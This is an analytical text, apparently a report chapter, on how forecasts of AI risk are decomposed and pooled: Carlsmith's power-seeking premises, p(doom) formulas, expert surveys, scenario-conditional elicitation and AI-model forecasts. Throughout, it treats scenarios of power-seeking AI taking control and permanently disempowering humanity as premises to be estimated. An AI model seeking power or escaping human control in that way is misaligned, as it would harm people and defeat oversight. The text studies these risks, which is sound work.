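The best-known attempt to divide AI risk into steps is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It covers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith estimates the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six estimates gives a chance of about 5% that such systems cause an existential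 catastrophe by 2070.

Other people then gave estimates for the same premises. The table includes estimates from two of the report's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer, and the combined May 2023 estimates of a group of superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

| Premise | Original report | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Superforecasters |
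|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
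| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No answer | 70% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that the systems would exist by 2070, but thought that unsafe ones would almost certainly do great damage if people built them. The anonymous reviewer expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to make safe, but trusted early warnings to prevent disasters. If both had learned that the systems would soon be affordable, Wallace's estimate of the chance of human disempowerment would have risen to about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's to under 4%.

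The 25% problem also appears in these real answers. Multiplying the probabilities for the first five premises gives a 1.7% chance of disempowerment by 2070 for Wallace and 3.2% for the anonymous reviewer. Averaging their answers to each premise before multiplying gives 7.7%, more than twice either one's own figure.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than the report to the first three premises, even though their total was lower. Multiplying those three gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for the report, so the superforecasters thought it about twice as likely that the world would reach the dangerous situation. But they were much more confident that people would then get out of it. They also gave only 40% to the last premise, which is largely a value judgment about how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Combining that premise with the others mixes people's values with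 their beliefs.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six median answers gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. This gap can appear even when every individual reasons consistently, because the median of the individuals' products needn't equal the product of the medians. Some superforecasters may also have estimated the total directly and arrived at a higher figure than their own steps implied.

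The choice of pooling rule makes an even bigger difference to the reviewers' totals. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad to more than 77% from Nate Soares. If we treat Soares's answer as exactly 77%, and another reviewer's "less than 0.001%" as exactly 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 17%, the median is 2.75% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad's estimate would raise the geometric mean of odds to 3.4%. A summary of the same twelve answers could therefore correctly give the combined estimate as 17% or as about 1%.

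Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but the report still shows the original six numbers. Doubling the probability of either the third or the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, would be enough to explain the change. Raising the third would mean that safe AI is harder to build than it had seemed, while raising the fifth would mean that people are worse at recovering from failures. Readers can't tell from the new total alone which of these he had come to believe, or whether he had changed his mind about several premises at once.

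All these figures are now out of date. Many forecasters expect very capable AI much sooner than the 65% for 2070 implied. Replacing that figure with 100% and leaving the other five unchanged raises the report's total from 5% to 8%. But what people have learned about AI since 2021 should also change their estimates for the other premises.

### Long chains of steps

Critics of the report objected that dividing a risk into many steps makes it look smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to lower the product. If the right probability for each of six steps is 99%, the right probability for the conclusion is about 94%, but a cautious person who never goes above 90% will get 53% at most.

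People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have probably handled several earlier problems badly, so someone who estimates each step from today's point of view will underestimate the chance that governments fail again. Finally, a catastrophe can happen in a way the steps don't cover, such as a company releasing a dangerous system by accident.

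Soares was among the reviewers who raised this worry, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, was the outcome that needed many things to go right. In that case, the same reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimated chance of survival. If a good outcome needs six successes, and a cautious person gives each a 90% chance, the chance of a good outcome is only 53%.

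Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his answers for the six premises multiply to about 44%. The gap could reflect the bias, or he may have been counting catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism in the report. He said that the estimate is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and that he would have added a percentage point or two for routes outside the premises. He also tried using only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Restating the premises positively, as ways for things to turn out well, didn't change the answer. As he acknowledged, these checks are weaker than they look because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

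His better reply is that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly may picture a vivid story and forget that every part of it must come true. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and they don't become more likely when a forecaster leaves those conditions unlisted. So the objection is a reason to compare step-by-step estimates with direct ones, but it doesn't show that the direct ones are better.

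### Four numbers behind p(doom)

A shorter chain can still hide very different expectations. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives within some period. If it does, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. The last, p₄, is the chance that an AI whose goals were good at first can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful. Doom can therefore come by two routes:

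p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner fill in the four numbers for several imaginary points of view, using illustrative values that no expert supplied. For three of the views, the table also shows the resulting chances of the outcomes other than doom.

| View | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | No such AI | AI without a takeover | Good AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
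| Every question is a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| AI will come, but humans will probably keep control | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
| AI will probably take over, but with good goals | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

All three views put the probability of doom between 15% and 20%, but they differ on what happens otherwise. In the first view, half of the total probability is that the technology never arrives in the period, while in the third, most of it is that AI governs us well. Forecaster E, who accepts only futures in which humans stay in control, would find 70% of the second view's probability acceptable and only 20% of the third's.

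Averaging the four inputs again gives a result that matches neither view. For the first and third views, the averages are 0.75, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.3. These imply a 25% chance of doom, which is higher than the 19% and 15% from the two views separately.

The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, and it counts every takeover by an AI with the wrong goals as doom. Someone who expects such an AI to leave people alive and fairly comfortable would need to add a fifth number to the formula.

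### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), the health economist Froolow argued that the spread of estimates matters at least as much as the central estimate. Froolow's method came from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they could live in so many places. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their idea by imagining that God flipped a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of no aliens at all, so finding none would not be surprising.

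Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. They gave probabilities for a version of the six premises without the 2070 deadline. A program then created 5,000 imaginary forecasters. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer at random for every premise and multiplied the answers.

About half of the imaginary forecasters put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI below 3%, while roughly one in twenty put it at 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of their estimates was 9.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%. Multiplying the survey's average answers gave 18.7%.

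Low totals are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one when we multiply the probabilities. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. If a sixth step is certain, the total stays at 1.3%, and any other answer lowers it.

Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is very high, and that finding out which would be more useful than refining the average. The essay compares this to buying a house after hearing that one local electrician did terrible work. The house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if that electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. An average of the two would be a poor guide to whether to rewire, so the buyer should first find out who did the wiring.

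This is good advice if the spread of answers reflects something about the world that people could discover. The survey can't show that it does. Its 42 respondents chose to take part and were already interested in the subject, and their answers measure their opinions. Respondents may also have understood some questions differently, as Froolow admitted.

Mixing different people's answers also creates combinations that nobody gave. One critic imagined a person who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another who gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program takes three answers from each person, the overall probability is about 0.1%, and the average over all possible mixtures is only 2.6%. Froolow replied that the survey's answers weren't strongly correlated across steps. But keeping each respondent's answers together raised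 the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, so mixing had removed nearly half of the average risk.

In Froolow's results, 7.6% of the simulated totals were above 35%. One reader pointed out that if these totals describe worlds we might be living in, the worlds above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the chance of catastrophe. The overall probability then can't be as low as 1.6%, and the right figure for placing a bet would be the arithmetic mean, 9.6%.

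The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for combining the opinions of people who have each weighed the evidence, but here it was very sensitive to extreme answers. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. So the argument for studying the spread is stronger than the case for the essay's low headline number.

### When experts hold different models

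Climate researchers argued about pooling expert estimates long before anyone did so for AI. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, suggested that when judgments are hard to combine, analysts should take the difficulty as a sign that they need a different kind of analysis rather than a better formula. Analysts were writing about climate policy as though they were advising a "benevolent world dictator" who needed one complete calculation of costs and benefits. That calculation requires a single number for every quantity, so analysts must combine experts' estimates even when the experts disagree about how the climate works. Many governments with different problems make the actual decisions, and Keith thought narrower studies would help them more reliably.

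Granger Morgan, who had worked with Keith on a survey of climate experts, recommended showing the range of expert judgement in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He argued that when experts have very different models of the science, combining their judgements may produce a distribution that represents nobody's view. The related paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, also discusses when combining expert judgements makes sense.

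Morgan was firmest that analysts should never combine experts' distributions and then feed the result into a non-linear model. A model is linear if averaging its inputs always gives the average of its outputs. Multiplying the probabilities of two uncertain steps is non-linear, which is why combining the estimates of two people who both believed 9% gave 25%.

Counting experts can't settle which model is right. If nine economists expect competition to push humans out of power and one expects the law to prevent it, the law doesn't necessarily have a one-in-ten chance of working. The nine may all have learned from the same textbook, but the arithmetic mean gives each of them as much weight as the one who disagrees.

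Still, pooled forecasts are often more accurate than individual ones, and part of the reason is mathematical. The Brier score measures error as the square of the difference between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose the catastrophe to which our original forecasters gave 1% and 50% doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts, 25.5%, scores 0.065, about half as much error. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, so it would be the same if the catastrophe happened.

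This guarantees only that the pool does better than its average member. The forecaster who said 1% would have beaten it easily. But we rarely know in advance who will be best, and pooling has also worked well in practice. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed over 200 publications on combining forecasts and found that it generally improved accuracy, often with just a simple average. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, the winning team pooled the answers of thousands of volunteers. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, reports that in two large comparisons the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the arithmetic mean or the median.

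Most of this evidence comes from questions that were resolved within months or a few years, so people could check thousands of forecasts and learn which methods worked. Nobody can do that for human extinction, and pooling doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Morgan gives the example of the speed of light. For more than two decades, the error ranges on the officially recommended values excluded the figure physicists now accept, even though the physicists who recommended those values had presumably tried to allow for systematic errors.

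Keith and Morgan also had a bigger worry than accuracy. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both said 2%, so any of the three rules would combine their estimates into 2%, which might turn out to be an excellent forecast. But a government couldn't tell from that figure whether to prepare for AI that arrives late and is hard to stop, or for AI that arrives early and gives plenty of warning.

An analyst can show the competing models by asking experts about them directly. Morgan describes how John Evans and colleagues did this in the 1990s for the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde. Their experts worked through a tree of possible biological processes and judged how likely each one was to be correct, so readers could see which process led to a high or low estimate. An analyst can also ask everyone to forecast under the same scenario. If the result must be a single number, it is safer to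 multiply each person's step probabilities before pooling the results, and to publish the step probabilities as well.

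## Comparing forecasts under the same scenario

To find out why people's forecasts differ, a researcher can describe a few scenarios for AI progress, then ask each person how likely each scenario is and what would happen in it. This method is called scenario-conditional elicitation. If two people disagree overall, their answers show whether they expect different progress or expect the same progress to have different effects. The answers can also reveal these differences between people whose overall forecasts agree.

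Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with two imaginary forecasters, here called G and H, who predict American economic growth in 2030.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| H | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

G's overall forecast is the weighted average 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%. If G accepted H's 10% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, G's overall forecast would drop to 2.6%, slightly below H's. If G instead kept the 40% and accepted H's growth forecasts, it would drop only to 3.84%. Even if G and H agreed about how AI affects the economy, most of their disagreement would remain, because it is mainly about how fast AI will improve.

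### A survey of economists and AI experts

The real forecasters in the study differed in the opposite way. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed them about the American economy but didn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 people who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers usually combined the AI company and policy groups as "AI experts".

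The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
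- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The instructions also warned that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay the use of AI that already existed.

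On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The 14.0% figure may well be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress.

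When a survey asks for a forecast in parts, a mistake about the speed of progress needn't spoil the other answers. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median in the original sample. But the median growth forecasts for 2030 under rapid progress were close, at 3.0% for LEAP's economists and 3.3% for the original ones.

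### Similar medians, wide uncertainty

When respondents forecast the economy without assuming a particular scenario, the groups mostly agreed. Every group's median for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%, close to the recent average of about 2.4%. The groups differed more in their forecasts for 2050, especially under rapid progress. The table also gives their forecasts of labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. This share was 62.6% in January 2025.

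| Median forecast for 2050 | Annual growth, no condition | Annual growth, rapid progress | Participation, no condition | Participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even these medians understate respondents' uncertainty about the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues also asked for a low figure that the outcome had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions within each group. For the economists, assuming rapid progress raised the standard deviation of growth in 2030 by a third, from 1.49 to 1.98 percentage points.

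The uncertainty about labor force participation was larger. Under rapid progress, the economists' combined distribution gave roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. It also gave about a one-in-ten chance that participation would be 65% or more, which is higher than it is now. AI experts disagreed widely about growth too. The middle half of their central forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10% a year.

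These possibilities hardly show in the overall forecasts, mostly because respondents gave the rapid scenario a low probability. A government that planned only for the economists' median forecast of 2.5% growth would have no plan for the rapid scenario, and those same economists are very unsure how many people would have jobs in it.

Respondents also said whether they would support six policies, and their forecasts do little to explain their answers. The economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other five policies, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Yet the public's forecasts of growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists'.

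### Splitting up the variance

Another economist, Cunningham, wrote in 2025, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," meaning that people differ over how fast AI will improve but mostly agree about what a given level of AI would do. This claim prompted Karger and colleagues to test it with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a group's forecasts by source.

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If we sort the numbers into groups, then by the law of total variance, the total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means.

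Suppose we pick forecaster G or H at random, pick a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. In the example, both forecasters' growth distributions have a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise.

Rapid progress occurs in 25% of the draws, the average of G's 40% and H's 10%. Four-fifths of those draws come from G, because G considers rapid progress four times as likely as H does. Average growth in the rapid scenario is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, two-fifths of the draws come from G and three-fifths from H, so average growth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.

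The gap between these averages is 5.36 points, so the variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39. Much of this variance would exist even if G and H gave the scenarios the same probabilities, because each is unsure which scenario will happen. The variance from this uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² = 6.90 for G and 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² = 2.59 for H, an average of 4.74. The remaining 0.65 comes from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

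We can divide the variance within scenarios in the same way. G's and H's own uncertainty about growth within each scenario contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. Their different central forecasts also contribute. In the rapid scenario, G forecasts 8% and H forecasts 6%, around an average of 7.6%, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. The same calculation for the other scenario gives 0.04. Weighting these variances by the scenarios' probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.

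| Source of the variance | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.74 | 78% |
| The forecasters disagree about how likely rapid progress is | 0.65 | 11% |
| Each forecaster is unsure about growth in a given scenario | 0.47 | 8% |
| The forecasters disagree about growth in a given scenario | 0.19 | 3% |
| Total | 6.05 | 100% |

G and H fit Cunningham's description. Their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for over three times as much of the variance as their disagreement about growth in a given scenario.

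### Results for growth and work

In the real forecasts, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounted for less than 1% of the variance in every case below.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030, economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
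| Growth in 2050, AI experts | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Participation in 2050, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Participation in 2050, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

For growth, most of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. If the economists had settled all their differences about growth in 2030, more than four-fifths of the variance would have remained. But in the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios makes up about 62% of the variance. Many of these experts were fairly confident in forecasts that others in the group rejected.

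Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. The forecasters' written explanations fit this. Some economists expected businesses to take decades to adopt AI, as they had with electricity and computers. Respondents who gave similar chances of rapid progress also disagreed about how many new jobs would replace the old ones, how long adoption would take to raise productivity, and how governments would respond.

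The economists disagreed about AI progress even though the share was only 0.3%. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ran from about 17% to 60%. The share is small partly because they expected rapid progress to change growth little. The variance from disagreement about scenario probabilities equals the variance of those probabilities times the square of the gap between the scenarios' average outcomes. That gap was 5.36 points for G and H but only about one point for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. If the economists' gap were ten times as large, the same disagreement about AI progress would contribute a hundred times as much variance.

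Cunningham may therefore still be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have included few of them. They also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. This makes it harder to see how much someone who expects 30% growth disagrees with everybody else.

### Coarse scenarios and dropped answers

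Two people who both assume rapid progress may still picture different AI. The rapid scenario includes software that outperforms office workers and robots that can work in any factory, and someone who pictures the robots as well as the software will probably expect more people to lose their jobs. The decomposition would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly made the same change, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

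They also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave low and high figures only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate, and both give rapid progress a 10% chance. One gives slow progress a 20% chance and the other 60%. Their growth forecasts for the combined scenario are then about 2.5% and 2.2%. The decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about AI's effects, although the two economists disagree only about its progress. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, compared with about half a point among the real economists, so combining the scenarios probably doesn't explain much of the result for growth.

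The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two experts who both assume slow progress up to 2030 may expect very different AI twenty years later. Disagreement within scenarios made up about 16% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation for 2030, and 62% for 2050. About 52 of those 62 points came from the combined slow and moderate scenario. Much of the 62% may therefore reflect different expectations about AI progress after 2030. Some of it may have nothing to do with AI, since immigration and retirement also affect participation.

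This objection is much weaker for 2030. For that year, the AI experts' disagreement about participation within scenarios still accounted for 16% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for their disagreement about scenario probabilities. So the main conclusion looks sound for the near future, but the most striking figure supporting it is hard to interpret.

The researchers also had to leave out some people's answers. They calculated each person's forecast for the combined scenario by removing the rapid scenario from the overall forecast, which was sometimes impossible. For example, if someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance and their growth forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points, that scenario alone contributes 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 to the variance of their overall forecast. If the overall forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points, its variance is only 4, so the combined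 scenario would need a negative variance.

This problem removed about 24% of the AI experts' answers and 42% of the public's for participation in 2050. People who give the rapid scenario a higher probability are more likely to be inconsistent in this way, so the exclusions may have removed some of those who most expected rapid progress. That would make disagreement about AI progress look smaller than it was. Some of the excluded people may also have been consistent. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecast, but a person like G, who expects growth near either 2% or 8%, has an overall forecast with two humps. Fewer than forty AI experts were left for participation in 2050, so a few unusual answers could change the result noticeably.

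A narrower condition leaves less room for different interpretations. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had several specific abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Experts can still disagree about how such a score would affect the risk, but they will at least be considering the same score.

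### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panellists to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a disaster in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's answers under slow and rapid progress up to 2030, and later cited the medians without a condition.

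| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The median is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. A reader who is sure that progress will be rapid can use the table's 5% for 2050 instead of 2%. But Karger and colleagues warn that the worlds in their rapid and slow scenarios may differ in ways other than the speed of progress, so the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the danger that faster progress adds.

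Most of these forecasts will be hard to check. Nobody can score forecasts for a scenario that doesn't happen, and if no catastrophe occurs by 2030, that will be only weak evidence against somebody who gave it a 1% chance. The cybercrime forecasts are easier to check. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so one of these forecasts should be testable within a few years.

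### What still divides forecasters within a scenario

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

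Most of the experts expect smaller disasters, with a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected an early block pointed out that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model and that the EU would gain new powers in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how products are used after release.

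On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because both models had already been released. It still shows a government was willing to act quickly, which should matter to anyone who relies on warnings being heeded.

Two experts could both put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid, even though one expects frequent accidents followed by strict regulation and the other expects few accidents and little regulation. Assuming the same scenario removes their differences about the speed of AI progress, but their matching forecasts still hide different expectations about how people will react.

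The panellists also disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% under slow progress. Panellists who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming involved in everything, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought war and disease would remain serious dangers in their own right. If AI helps somebody design a virus and millions die because hospitals were unprepared, the two groups may disagree about whether AI caused the deaths.

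Other LEAP surveys found similar differences behind matching forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who roughly agreed about AI's effects for incompatible reasons. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

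### Forecasts by AI models

Unlike people, AI models don't tire of answering the same question under many conditions. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

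The dashboard uses four models, at most one from each family, that score highly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, all built by OpenAI or Anthropic. The published figure is the median of the models' forecasts, weighted equally.

Four models estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Their median was 6%, and their answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore answered between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5.

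AIRO's medians for other dates were also higher than the experts', at 0.47% versus 0.3% by 2030 and 12.3% versus 5% by 2100. We can't tell from these overall figures why the models' forecasts were higher. The experts gave 5% for 2050 if progress is rapid. The models might give a similar figure under that condition but assign a higher probability to rapid progress, or they might give higher figures at any speed of progress. The institute could find out by giving the models LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios.

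AIRO's conditional forecasts use a different measure of progress. Each model forecasts the highest score any model will reach on the Epoch index in six months, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than forecast. In September 2026, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. The models also estimated the risk at a higher score, one they gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that assuming this higher score increased the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

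Letting each model choose its own high score helps show how its forecast depends on its own expectations, but makes it hard to compare models with one another. One might have assumed a score of 178 and another 185. If their risk estimates then differed, the difference could reflect disagreement about how dangerous AI is at a given score, or just the different scores they assumed.

AI models are good at forecasting ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He added that we still need to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional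 questions, and he listed conditional forecasts first.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the result for ordinary questions. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and worked largely alone, without the discussion and regular updating that normally make them accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it also raises a problem that bears directly on AIRO. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen. Copying a market is a good strategy when many people have bet on a question that will soon be settled, but for human extinction a model can copy only other people's guesses.

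*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models, without web access, the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median probability of extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

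Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that AI systems "may thus convey a consensus" that doesn't exist among humans. The models also gave similar answers about the most likely cause, choosing loss of control over AI 88% of the time, ahead of competition, accidents within organisations and deliberate misuse. Newer models gave more similar probabilities than older ones. This could mean that they are getting closer to the truth, or that they learned from more of the same text.

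## Finding the questions that divide forecasters

The LEAP panellists still disagreed after they had all assumed the same speed of AI progress. Scenario writers have to guess what divides forecasters, and for any two forecasters the speed of progress may be the wrong guess. Researchers can also ask the people who disagree which questions, once answered, would change their minds.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

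A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main question. Suppose J supports an international treaty to slow AI development but would drop the idea if inspectors couldn't find secret data centres. K opposes the treaty only because K expects governments to hide data centres successfully. Whether inspectors can find secret data centres is then a crux for both of them. It is called a double crux because they answer it differently and the answer could change either one's mind. J and K can set the treaty aside and look into whether inspectors could find the data centres using satellites and electricity records.

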